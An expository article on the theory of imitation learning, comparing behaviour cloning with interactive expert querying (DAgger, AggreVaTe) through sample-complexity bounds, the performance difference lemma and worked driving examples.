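# Sample complexity of behaviour cloning and of actively querying an expert, and the role of mu-recoverability

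## Imitation learning in an episodic decision process

Imitation learning is a form of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying an expert, without receiving a score for its own performance. It suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can define, such as driving a car, flying a helicopter or grasping an object with a robot arm. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) lists two uses, robotics and distillation, in which a smaller language model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

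The expert can record demonstrations in advance for the learner to study, or the learner can attempt the task itself and ask what the expert would do in the situations it reaches. Both take up the expert's time. If the expert has only a fixed amount of time, should the learner use it for recorded demonstrations or for answers to its own questions?

Asking an expert questions seems better than learning from recordings alone. A good driver, for example, seldom leaves the lane, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of getting back into it. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, present this gap as the main problem with learning from recordings. But an expert who answers questions has to be available while the learner practises, which can be expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also questioned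 whether asking the expert saves samples, or whether theorists had been too pessimistic in their analysis of learning from recordings. Settling this takes a precise model of the task and an agreed way to count samples.

### The decision process

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step t the learner is in a state sₜ from a set S and picks an action aₜ from a set A. The next state is random, with probabilities Pₜ that depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier (the Markov property). The first state is drawn from a fixed starting distribution. Each step also has a reward rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) between 0 and 1. The imitation learner never sees the rewards and doesn't know the transition probabilities.

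A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use a different rule at each step. Running it for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from step 1 to step H. The value of the policy is its expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 1 to H,

which lies between 0 and H. Write πᴱ for the expert's policy and πᴸ for the learner's. The expert here is deterministic: it has exactly one action for each state and step, including states it would never enter by itself. Nobody assumes that it is optimal. The learner's task is to do as well as the expert, however good or bad the expert may be.

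Two further functions give the expected reward from step t to the end of the episode. Vₜ(s) is this reward when a policy starts in state s. Qₜ(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and the policy takes over from the next step. A superscript denotes the policy, with E for the expert. The gap Qᴱₜ(s, πᴱ(s)) − Qᴱₜ(s, a) is the expected reward lost by taking action a once instead of the expert's action and then following the expert. Mu-recoverability is an upper limit on this loss.

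A car drives on a road beside a ditch for H = 10 steps. On the road there are two actions: the correct one earns 1 and keeps the car on the road, while the wrong one earns 0 and puts it in the ditch, where it stays and earns nothing whatever the driver does. The expert always takes the correct action on the road, so J(πᴱ) = 10. At step 1, Qᴱ is 10 for the correct action and 0 for the wrong one. At step 10, the values are 1 and 0, so the wrong action loses ten times as much reward at step 1 as at step 10. If the expert could drive out of the ditch in one step, the wrong action at step 1 would lose only 2, the reward for that step and the next.

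### The offline and active settings

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines both settings, and *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) restates them for a deterministic expert. In the offline setting, which both papers call "no-interaction", the learner receives N trajectories, without rewards, from N independent runs of the expert's policy. It cannot act in the environment or query the expert.

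In the active setting, the learner starts with no demonstrations. It acts in the environment for N episodes and may ask for the expert's action in its current state. Other authors call this setting "online" or "interactive", and the details vary a little. In Foster and colleagues' version, the expert labels every state of every episode. DAgger and AggreVaTe, the best-known algorithms that rely on an expert during training, work in the active setting.

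In both settings the learner outputs a policy πᴸ, which is judged by its suboptimality, J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ). This suboptimality is random because πᴸ depends on random data. Some theorems bound its average over the data, while others give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen small δ.

For equal N, the active learner is at least as powerful as the offline one. As Rajaraman and colleagues explained in 2020, it can query the expert at every step and take the action the expert gives, which produces N expert trajectories, as the offline learner has. It remains uncertain whether the active learner can do better with its N episodes, and on which problems.

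The choice to compare learners at equal N treats a recorded demonstration of H steps as equivalent to an episode with up to H expert answers, because N counts episodes. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) instead assign a cost of 1 to each recorded state-action pair and a cost of C ≥ 1 to each answer, so N_off demonstrations and N_int answers together cost H·N_off + C·N_int. With H = 1,000 and C = 3, ten demonstrations cost about as much as 3,333 answers. A learner that queries the expert only occasionally therefore compares much more favourably under this measure than when episodes are counted.

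### What a rate promises

Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, which here means the smallest N that brings the suboptimality down to a chosen ε. Theorists usually state it as the rate at which suboptimality falls as N grows. A rate of |S|H/N, where |S| is the number of states, means that N must be about |S|H/ε. With 100 states, a horizon of 50 and a target of ε = 5, which is a tenth of the largest possible reward, the learner needs about 1,000 episodes. With a rate of |S|H²/N, it would need about 50,000.

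These rates depend on the number of states because they are for tabular problems, which have finitely many states and no assumed link between the expert's choices in different states. The learner therefore has to learn the choice in each state separately. If the learner instead selects from a finite list of candidate policies, the logarithm of the list's length typically replaces the number of states in the rate.

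An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's suboptimality stays below the stated rate on every problem of a given kind. A lower bound shows that, for any algorithm, there is some problem of that kind on which its suboptimality reaches the stated rate. Lower bounds are harder to prove because, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains in a chapter on the subject, they apply to all estimators, including those not yet invented. The usual proof constructs a family of problems that require different actions but that a learner cannot distinguish using the data.

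When an upper and a lower bound agree, their common value is the minimax rate, the best guarantee that any learner can have on the worst problem. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case without additional assumptions, as *Minimax optimal subgroup identification* (2023) notes for a different statistical problem. Additional assumptions can lower the rate if they exclude the worst problems.

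In 2010 Ross and Bagnell published a small decision process in which a policy that errs with probability ε can lose on the order of H²ε. Ten years later, Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that behaviour cloning, the plain supervised learning of the expert's actions from its trajectories, has a loss of exactly zero on that process after a single demonstration. The example proves that a policy with a small error rate can be very bad, but it isn't a lower bound for behaviour cloning because it doesn't prove that a learner with N demonstrations has to end up with such a policy.

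Even a true minimax rate leaves out constant factors. Two bounds "match" if one is at most a fixed multiple of the other, and few papers work out the multiple. Many results match only up to logarithms, and a factor of log N is already about 7 at N = 1,000. Suboptimality can never exceed H, so the full form of a rate is something like min{H, |S|H²/N}, and in the numerical example above the second term is larger than H until N passes 5,000. Rates also depend on the scale of the rewards. Foster and colleagues let the total reward of an episode range up to R, which equals H in the worst case when the reward at each step is at most 1 but may be far smaller, so a reader has to convert their rates before comparing them with older ones.

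The main limitation of the minimax rate is probably that it describes the worst case, and the worst problem can change as N grows. In the construction that Rajaraman and colleagues used in 2020, all but two of the states have probability 1/(N+1) each under the starting distribution, so N independent draws miss any particular one of them more than a third of the time. These states become rarer as N increases. On one fixed process with finitely many states, the loss may fall much faster than the minimax rate suggests.

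### Two error rates

"How often does the learner disagree with the expert?" has two answers, depending on whose episodes one looks at:

- the error rate in the expert's states: the probability that πᴸ and πᴱ choose differently in state sₜ, averaged over the H steps, when the expert is the one acting;
- the error rate in the learner's states: the same average, when the learner is the one acting.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares the learner's expected loss on states the expert visits with its expected loss on states the learner visits. Ordinary supervised learning minimises the first, but the second describes the learner in use, because its actions determine which states it sees next.

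Suppose that the learner in the car example picks the wrong action on the road with probability 0.1 at every step. The expert is always on the road, so the learner's error rate in the expert's states is 0.1. The learner is still on the road at step t with probability 0.9 to the power t − 1, so it spends an average of about 6.5 of the ten steps there. It has no demonstrations from the ditch, so it may agree or disagree with the expert there. Its error rate in its own states is 0.41 if it always disagrees in the ditch, and 0.065, lower than in the expert's states, if it always agrees. The two error rates are guaranteed to be equal only when the rate in the expert's states is zero, because the learner then visits the same states as the expert.

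The two rates also differ in how they can be measured. An offline learner can estimate the first by holding back a few demonstrations. It has no comparable way to estimate the second, because the demonstrations don't include the expert's actions in states that only the learner visits. An active learner can get an unbiased estimate of the second by playing one episode with its current policy and querying the expert at every step, as Rajaraman and colleagues observed in 2021. But the distribution of states changes whenever the learner changes its policy, so each estimate applies only to the policy that played the episode.

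### The performance difference lemma

An error rate says how often the learner errs and nothing about what the errors cost. The performance difference lemma, which Viano and colleagues credit to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), connects the two:

J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ) = Σₜ E[ Qᴱₜ(sₜ, πᴱ(sₜ)) − Qᴱₜ(sₜ, πᴸ(sₜ)) ], with the states sₜ from the learner's episodes.

Each action the learner takes in its episode would lose some amount of expected reward, relative to the expert's action, if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The learner's suboptimality is exactly the expected sum of these losses over the episode.

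The proof that Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give (in terms of costs, so with the signs reversed) uses a chain of mixed policies. Let Mₜ be the policy that lets the learner play the first t steps and the expert play the rest. Then M₀ is the expert, and the last policy in the chain is the learner. For H = 3,

J(M₀) − J(M₃) = [J(M₀) − J(M₁)] + [J(M₁) − J(M₂)] + [J(M₂) − J(M₃)],

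because every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Such a sum is called telescoping, and the same cancellation works for any H. Now look at one bracket, J(Mₜ₋₁) − J(Mₜ). Under both policies the learner plays the first t − 1 steps, so both arrive at step t with the same distribution of states and the same expected reward so far. At step t the first plays the expert's action and the second the learner's. From step t + 1 on, the expert plays in both. The difference between them is therefore the expected gap in Qᴱ at step t, in states that the learner reached, and adding up the brackets gives the lemma.

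The car example agrees with the lemma. At step 1 the learner errs with probability 0.1, and an error loses 10 units of value, so the step contributes 1 to the sum. At step 2 the car is still on the road with probability 0.9, the learner errs with probability 0.1, and an error loses 9, so the step contributes 0.81. The contributions shrink to about 0.04 at step 10 and total 4.14, which matches the gap between the expert's value of 10 and the learner's directly computed value of 5.86. Disagreements in the ditch add nothing because no action there changes anything, so the lemma attributes the whole loss to the step at which the car left the road. The proof does not require a good expert, and the term is negative wherever the learner's action is better than the expert's.

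Ross and Bagnell also give a mirror image of the lemma, which follows from exchanging the two policies:

J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ) = Σₜ E[ Qᴸₜ(sₜ, πᴱ(sₜ)) − Vᴸₜ(sₜ) ], with the states sₜ from the expert's episodes.

Both identities give the same number but divide it up differently. The mirror-image identity uses the states that appear in recorded demonstrations, and it calculates the loss from a mistake assuming that the learner keeps acting afterwards, with all its other faults. The original identity uses states that only the learner's own episodes reveal, and the loss from a mistake depends on how well the expert could recover from it.

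## Why behaviour cloning's loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Behaviour cloning trains on the expert's states, so the mirror-image identity is the natural one for bounding its loss. Let eₜ be the probability that the learner and the expert choose differently at step t of the expert's episodes, and let e be the average of eₜ over the H steps, which is the error rate in the expert's states. When the two agree, step t adds nothing to the sum in the identity. When they disagree, it adds at most H − t + 1, since no policy can earn more than that from step t to the end. This gives

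J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ) ≤ H·e₁ + (H − 1)·e₂ + … + 1·e_H ≤ H²e.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the bound H²e and attributed the H² factor to compounding errors, in which one mistake leads to more.

At about the same time, Syed and Schapire gave a short proof without value functions in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. Let the expert play an episode, and call the episode bad if the learner would have chosen differently at any step. The probability of a bad episode is at most e₁ + … + e_H, which equals He. The learner produces every good episode with the same probability as the expert, so it earns the same reward from those. The expert earns at most H in a bad episode, and the learner earns at least zero in whatever episode it produces instead. The loss is therefore at most He × H = H²e.

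In this proof, one factor of H is the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other is the reward that a mistake can lose. If that possible loss doesn't grow with the horizon, the second factor disappears. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's argument to tasks in which an episode either succeeds or fails, and the bound falls to the order of H·e.

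The middle expression in the bound also depends on when the errors occur. If eₜ is the same at every step, it equals e·H(H + 1)/2, about half of H²e. It reaches H²e only if all the errors occur at the first step. The inequality can't be improved by more than a constant factor, and Foster and colleagues note that it is tight even for decision processes with three states.

### A road with a permanent ditch

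We can extend the earlier car example, with its permanent ditch, by giving the road several states. In each road state, one action is right and leads to another road state, while any other action leads to the ditch. Every step that begins on the road now gives a reward of 1, even if the driver makes a mistake on that step, and the expert's total reward is still H.

Suppose H = 100 and the learner picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each step on the road. It is still on the road at step t with probability 0.999ᵗ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities gives its expected reward, (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰)/0.001, or about 95.2, so it loses about 4.8. It leaves the road in fewer than one episode in ten, but when it does, it loses about half of the episode's reward on average. If each mistake reduced the reward by only 1 and the learner stayed on the road, it would lose 0.1 on average at the same error rate.

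With the error rate fixed at 0.001, the loss grows with the horizon as follows:

| Horizon H | Expected loss | H²e/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 200 | 18.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 almost quadruples the loss. The quadratic growth slows as H approaches 1/e (1,000 steps here), because by then the car has probably already left the road and the loss can't exceed H.

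If a learner errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards, its average error rate over 100 steps is also 0.001, but it loses 9.9, nearly H²e = 10. An offline learner that measures only its average error rate can't distinguish these two policies, although one loses twice as much.

### How small the error rate becomes with N demonstrations

The bound H²e takes the error rate e as given. To get a sample complexity from it, we also need to know how small N demonstrations can make e.

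In a tabular problem, behaviour cloning copies the expert's action for each pair of state and step that appears in the demonstrations, and picks an arbitrary action for every other pair. It treats each step separately because the expert may use a different rule at every step. The expert is deterministic, so one observation of a pair is enough to learn its action there, and the learner can err only on pairs it has not observed. Its error rate at step t is therefore at most the probability that the expert, in a new episode, is in a state at step t that no demonstration visited at step t. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

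Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step t with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected missing mass. With N = 100, a state of probability 0.1 contributes only about 0.000003, because the data almost certainly include it. A state of probability 0.0001 contributes about 0.0001, because the expert hardly ever visits it. The contribution is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is about 0.0037. Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2020 that it never exceeds 4/(9N), whatever p is. With |S| states, the expected missing mass at each step is therefore at most 4|S|/(9N), and so is the expected error rate. Inserting this into H²e gives

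expected loss of behaviour cloning ≤ (4/9)·|S|H²/N.

The number of actions doesn't appear, because the calculation counts every choice in an unseen state as an error. The error falls in proportion to 1/N, while many statistical estimates improve only with the square root of the sample size. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, attribute this faster rate to the learner replaying the expert's action wherever it has seen one, which leaves only the unseen states as a source of loss.

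For a road with 100 states, the calculation guarantees an expected error rate of at most 0.001 after about 44,000 demonstrations. When H = 100, the expected loss is then at most 10. Those demonstrations contain 4.4 million recorded actions, but the expert's policy has only 10,000 choices, one for each state and step. The recordings include the common states thousands of times but may still miss some of the rare ones.

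The missing mass varies little between datasets, so a loss far above the average is unlikely. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most a constant times |S|H²/N + √|S|·H² log(H/δ)/N. With many states, the first term usually dominates unless δ is extremely small.

### A lower bound for every offline learner

The upper bound multiplies the largest error rate that can remain after N demonstrations by the largest loss that a given error rate can cause. These two worst cases may never occur together, or a better offline learner might avoid one of them. Foster and colleagues later replaced the error rate in the first part of the argument with log loss, which measures the probability the learner assigns to the expert's action.

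Ross and Bagnell's example doesn't settle this, because behaviour cloning solves it after one demonstration. The road example has the same defect if the expert drives through the same hundred states in the same order in every episode, because one demonstration then shows the learner every action it needs. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 still exists and loses 4.8, but no sensible learner would end up with it. A proper lower bound needs a problem in which N demonstrations leave out information that every learner needs to act well.

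Rajaraman and colleagues built such a problem in 2020 by adding rare states to the road. One state is the ditch, which they call the bad state. One road state is common, and each of the other |S| − 2 has probability 1/(N + 1). After every right action, the environment draws the next road state from these probabilities, regardless of the current one. A right action gives a reward of 1, while a wrong one gives 0 and sends the learner to the ditch for the rest of the episode. The expert's action for each state and step is chosen at random from the |A| available actions, independently of the others, and fixed before any data are collected. Knowing what the expert does in a state at step 3 therefore gives no information about what it does there at step 4.

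The proof computes the learner's loss averaged over all the experts that this procedure could produce. If the average loss is large, at least one expert must cause a loss that large, and that expert together with its road is the hard problem. The calculation has four steps:

1. Given the data, all experts consistent with the recorded actions are equally likely. In an unseen state, any action the learner picks is therefore wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|, which is at least 1/2.
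2. At each step on the road, the learner is in a particular rare state with probability 1/(N + 1), and the N demonstrations have all missed that state at that step with probability of about 0.37. Adding up the rare states gives a probability g of about 0.37(|S| − 2)/(N + 1) that the learner is in an unseen state.
3. The draws at different steps are independent. A learner that copies the expert wherever it can meets an unseen state in the first half of the episode with probability of about 1 − (1 − g) to the power H/2, which is close to gH/2 when that number is small. A learner that departs from known expert actions only reaches the ditch sooner.
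4. A wrong guess in the first half loses all the reward of the second half, which is H/2. The expected loss is therefore at least about 1/2 × gH/2 × H/2 = gH²/8.

Since g is proportional to |S|/N, the loss is at least a constant times |S|H²/N. The theorem published by Rajaraman and colleagues holds for three or more states and two or more actions, and its full lower bound is a constant times min{H, |S|H²/N}.

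With 102 states, 100 of them rare, two actions, H = 100 and N = 99,999, g is about 0.00037, and the four steps give a lower bound of 0.46 on the loss. This bound is somewhat loose because the steps ignore mistakes in the second half of the episode. Summing over all 100 steps gives behaviour cloning an expected loss of 0.92 on this road, which rises to 3.65 if the horizon doubles to 200. The general upper bound for H = 100 is about 4.5, roughly five times the expected loss here.

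A state contributes most to the missing mass when its probability is 1/(N + 1), so the construction uses the most harmful states that the upper bound allows. These states are the most harmful only for that N. With the same probabilities, ten times as many demonstrations would reduce the loss on the road just described by a factor of about 8,000.

### Why asking the expert doesn't help on this road

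An active learner can't avoid this loss, even though it can choose its own actions and ask about any state it reaches. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the same lower bound of |S|H²/N holds for every active learner, even when the expert is deterministic.

The result depends on what the learner may ask. Under the protocol, the learner plays N policies, one per episode, and may base each policy on everything it has seen in earlier episodes. At each step it finds out the expert's action in its current state, but it may play a different action. Queries carry no penalty, so the learner may collect up to NH answers. It can't ask about states it hasn't reached or choose the state in which an episode begins.

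Because the next road state never depends on the earlier ones, we can assume that the environment draws all the road states for the N episodes in advance, in a table with a row for each episode and a column for each step. A learner that always takes the expert's action sees the whole table, which is the same information as N demonstrations. A learner that takes a different action at some step drives into the ditch and never sees the rest of that row. Querying the expert from the ditch doesn't help, because every action there has the same result. So whatever its strategy, the active learner sees at most N road states at each step, like the offline learner, and the four steps of the proof apply to it too.

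In the example with 102 states, a learner that could ask about any state at any step without travelling there would need only 10,100 questions, one for each of the 101 road states at each of the 100 steps, to learn the expert's entire policy and reduce its loss to zero. The active learner can ask only about the states it reaches, and no action on this road makes a rare state more likely to appear. Most of the answers it receives therefore concern the common state, so it may receive almost ten million answers and still expect to lose 0.92.

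The upper and lower bounds together make |S|H²/N the minimax rate in both settings, and behaviour cloning attains it. In the worst case, DAgger, AggreVaTe and any other algorithm that queries the expert can improve on this rate by at most a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues add that this result applies only to the worst case, and doesn't imply that behaviour cloning does better than other algorithms on the more structured problems found in practice.

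Here, the learner makes its first mistake in a state that is in the expert's own distribution but too rare to have appeared in the data. The learner cannot recover after that mistake, so the difficulty isn't that recordings of good driving lack examples of recovery. Such examples wouldn't help even if the expert could supply them.

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better. On this road, it can identify the right action from them alone, because every other action leads to the ditch. For tabular problems, Rajaraman and colleagues gave an algorithm that uses known transition probabilities to reduce the loss to the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N. It copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations, and elsewhere chooses actions so that its visits to states and actions match the expert's as closely as possible. Ignoring constants, the improvement is a factor of √H, which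 is ten at H = 100.

They also proved that even this learner must lose on the order of |S|H/N in the worst case. The proof uses a different process, in which every action keeps the learner in its first state for the whole episode and only the expert's actions earn reward, so knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help.

Swamy and colleagues obtained the H^(3/2)/N rate by allowing the learner unlimited practice in a simulator and counting only the demonstrations towards N. Their learner repeatedly replays the known expert actions in the simulator to estimate more accurately how often the expert visits each state. In the active setting, however, every practice episode counts towards N, and an episode that tries a wrong action yields less information than one that follows the expert.

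The proof of the lower bound for active learners assumes that even the expert couldn't drive out of the ditch after the learner's mistake, so it doesn't apply to roads where the expert could.

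## How DAgger and AggreVaTe query the expert

If the expert can drive out of the ditch, the learner can find out how by querying the expert from the ditch. But the learner's policy determines which states it needs to ask about, and that policy changes as it learns from the answers.

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, avoids this difficulty by fixing the policy one step at a time. The learner asks for the expert's action in a sample of starting states and trains a policy for step 1. It then plays that policy for one step, asks about the states it reaches, and trains a separate policy for step 2, and so on up to step H. The earlier policies never change, so each new policy trains on the distribution of states in which it will later act. Barnes explains in the lecture slides *Introduction to Imitation Learning* that each policy has to learn to correct the mistakes of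 the earlier ones.

With H = 1,000, however, the learner has to train 1,000 policies in sequence, and it has no complete policy until the last one is ready. If it plays 20 episodes for each policy, it needs 20,000 episodes and uses only one expert answer from each episode. Ross and colleagues concluded that Forward training was unsuitable for most real applications. The 2010 paper also proposed SMILe, which starts with the expert in full control and gradually raises the probability that a growing mixture of learned policies acts instead. This produces one policy for all steps, but that policy chooses at random among the learned policies, some of which are worse than others.

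### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single deterministic policy and can stop after any number of iterations. Iteration i consists of the following steps:

1. Choose a probability βᵢ. At each step of an episode, the expert acts with probability βᵢ and the learner's current policy πᵢ acts otherwise.
2. Play one or more episodes with this mixture and record every state.
3. Ask for the expert's action in each recorded state, including those where the learner acted.
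4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to the data from all earlier iterations.
5. Train the next policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
6. Repeat with a smaller β.

The first iteration usually sets β = 1, so its data are ordinary demonstrations and the policy trained on them is the one behaviour cloning would produce. In later iterations the learner often steers the car, and the expert's answer is only added to the dataset. After the last iteration, the algorithm returns the policy that performs best in validation. DAgger queries the expert at every state visited, whereas Li and Zhang later studied a version that queries at only one state per round.

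Letting the expert act some of the time is optional, but it can help early on, when the learner's policies make many mistakes and can spend whole episodes in states that a better policy would never reach. If βᵢ is the probability that the expert acts at each step of iteration i, the proof requires only that the average of the βᵢ tends to zero. For example, if H = 100 and β starts at 1 and halves at each iteration, the expert still acts about six times per episode at iteration 5, but by iteration 11 the learner acts alone in more than nine in ten episodes. The simplest version sets β to zero after the first iteration.

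### Regret

The proof that retraining on a growing dataset solves the problem comes from online learning, a theory of repeated decisions. A proof is needed because each new policy may reach new states and make new mistakes there.

In each round i of an online learning problem, the learner commits to a decision πᵢ and then finds out the loss function ℓᵢ, which gives the loss of every decision it could have made. An opponent may choose these functions in response to the learner's earlier decisions. Nobody can guarantee a small total loss under these conditions, since the opponent could make every decision costly. The theory therefore compares the learner with the best single decision in hindsight. After K rounds,

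regret = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π), with i running from 1 to K.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round tends to zero, whatever losses the opponent chooses. Follow-the-Leader, a natural candidate that always picks the decision with the smallest total loss so far, can fail to achieve this. Suppose that in the first round choice A has a loss of 0.5 and choice B has a loss of 0. In every later round, the opponent assigns a loss of 1 to whichever choice has the smaller total so far and 0 to the other. After another 100 rounds, Follow-the-Leader has lost at least 100, while always picking A or always picking B would have lost about 50, so its average regret stays near 0.5.

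It fails because one round is enough to change the leader completely. If the loss functions are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, the leader changes less and less as rounds accumulate. The resulting average regret is on the order of log(K)/K, according to Kakade and Sun. A count of wrong actions isn't convex, so the theory for DAgger uses a substitute loss that is convex and never smaller than the count.

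Step 5 of DAgger is Follow-the-Leader, because it picks the policy that fits all the data so far. Other no-regret algorithms, such as online gradient descent, can replace it (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018).

### From low regret to a low error rate

To apply the theory, let ℓᵢ(π) be the loss of policy π in the states that πᵢ visits, and suppose for simplicity that the expert never acts. The argument has three steps:

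1. The loss ℓᵢ(πᵢ) measures how well πᵢ agrees with the expert in its own states.
2. By the definition of regret, the average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) over the K iterations equals the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight plus the average regret.
3. The smallest number in a list can't exceed the average, so at least one policy in the sequence has a loss in its own states no larger than this sum.

Suppose four successive policies have error rates of 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 in the states they each visit, an average of 0.20. If the best single policy would have had an error rate of 0.05 across all the states collected, the average regret is 0.15. At least one of the four policies must have an error rate no higher than the average, and here the best has 0.08. A learner that can't tell which policy is best can pick one at random before each episode, for an expected error rate of 0.20.

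Online learning treats the changing distribution of states, which causes the trouble for supervised learning, as the opponent's move. It allows any opponent, including one whose choices depend on the states the learner last visited. If the expert acts some of the time, the recorded states differ slightly from those the learner would reach alone. When β, the probability that the expert acts, falls geometrically, this difference adds a term that shrinks roughly as log(H)/K.

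A low error rate in the learner's own states guarantees a small loss of reward only if there is a limit on how much reward a single mistake can lose, and mu-recoverability provides that limit.

The reduction also doesn't settle how many episodes the learner needs, though Ross and colleagues give some bounds on the number of iterations. With unlimited data in each iteration, about H iterations, up to logarithms, are enough to find a policy whose error rate is within roughly 1/H of that of the best policy in hindsight, or about one extra mistake per episode. With a fixed number of episodes per iteration, their general bound requires on the order of H² iterations, which is 10,000 for H = 100 before constants and logarithms. They suggest that a finer analysis could reduce this to about H.

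But these counts are relative to the best policy in hindsight, whose own error depends on the policy class and on the states the learner visited. The counts don't include the number of states, and their constants depend on the loss function, so they can't be compared directly with behaviour cloning's |S|H²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues objected in 2021 that the reduction doesn't show in advance how small the error rate becomes as a function of N, and therefore can't distinguish between learners that have different access to the expert. They then derived this dependence on N for tabular problems.

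### The 2011 experiments

When DAgger appeared, the evidence that it needed less data than behaviour cloning was experimental. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games and a handwriting task.

In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, a human expert supplied the steering for a kart on a track that floats in space. The learner was a linear controller that took a 25-by-19-pixel image as input five times a second. Each of the 20 iterations added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. With SMILe, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 iterations. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 iterations and never after 15.

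The expert in *Super Mario Bros.* was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the outcome of each move. The learner received only a description of the screen. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's character travelled 3,030 units on average when β halved at each iteration, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first iteration. Under behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

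For handwriting recognition, the learner read words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help predict the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter as input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the learner's own guess as input, reached 85.5%. The gain is small, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

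These results show that DAgger can make much better use of labels than behaviour cloning, but they don't test the dependence on H, since none of the experiments varied the horizon. They also don't isolate the effect of querying, because behaviour cloning was short of recovery data and its linear controller probably couldn't reproduce the expert however much data it had, especially in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert had information the learner couldn't see. The controller's limits would explain why behaviour cloning's performance levelled off in the games, whereas in a tabular problem its error falls steadily as demonstrations accumulate.

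In practice, the expert often has better information than the learner, partly because a program is cheaper to query than a person. Kakade and Sun describe an off-road racing project in which the expert was a planner with expensive sensors and plenty of computing power. The learner had to choose steering and throttle using cheap on-board sensors.

### Why the cost of a mistake matters

DAgger doesn't use rewards, so it treats every disagreement with the expert alike. Ross and Bagnell showed the danger of this in 2014 with the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is always to go straight, which is easy to imitate. Over 100 steps, a policy that drives off the cliff at the first step and then agrees with the expert has an error rate of 0.01 in the states it visits. A policy that stays on the road but makes five harmless mistakes has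 an error rate of 0.05, so it ranks as worse if policies are judged only by how often they agree with the expert.

Their algorithm AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, replaces right-or-wrong labels with costs. The cost of a step can be taken as 1 minus its reward, and the cost-to-go of an action is the total cost from that step to the end of the episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To collect one example, the algorithm does the following:

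1. Pick a step t uniformly at random between 1 and H.
2. Start an episode and let the learner's current policy play up to step t − 1.
3. At step t, try some action, for instance one chosen at random.
4. Let the expert play from step t + 1 to the end.
5. Record the state, the step, the action and the cost-to-go.

After collecting a batch of examples, the algorithm adds them to the earlier data and trains a new policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. A simple way to do this is to fit a function that predicts each action's cost-to-go and pick the action with the lowest prediction. The algorithm then repeats the process with the new policy. In the first iteration, the expert also plays the opening steps.

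Suppose a car has ten steps left and reaches a bump in the road with a gap on one side. The expert steers through the gap and earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its cost-to-go is 0. Driving straight over the bump loses one step's reward but keeps the car on the road, so the cost-to-go is 1. Steering to the side without the gap leaves the car permanently in a ditch, so the cost-to-go is 10. A right-or-wrong label marks the last two actions as equally wrong.

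If the learner can see the gap, either kind of label teaches it to steer through. Now suppose that there is fog, the expert can still see the gap but the learner can't, and the gap is on the left 60% of the time. The learner has to choose one action for every bump:

| Learner's action in fog | Disagrees with expert | Average cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 40% | 4 |
| Always straight | 100% | 1 |
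| Always right | 60% | 6 |

Training on right-or-wrong labels selects "always left", which sends the car into the ditch at four in ten bumps. Training on costs selects "always straight", which never agrees with the expert but incurs only a quarter of the cost. Cost labels help here because the learner can't avoid every mistake and some mistakes are worse than others. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) represents both kinds of feedback as a list with one penalty for each action. If the gap is on the left, an action label gives penalties of 0, 10 and 10 for left, straight and right, because it has to give every wrong action the penalty for the worst possible mistake. A cost label gives the costs-to-go, which are 0, 1 and 10.

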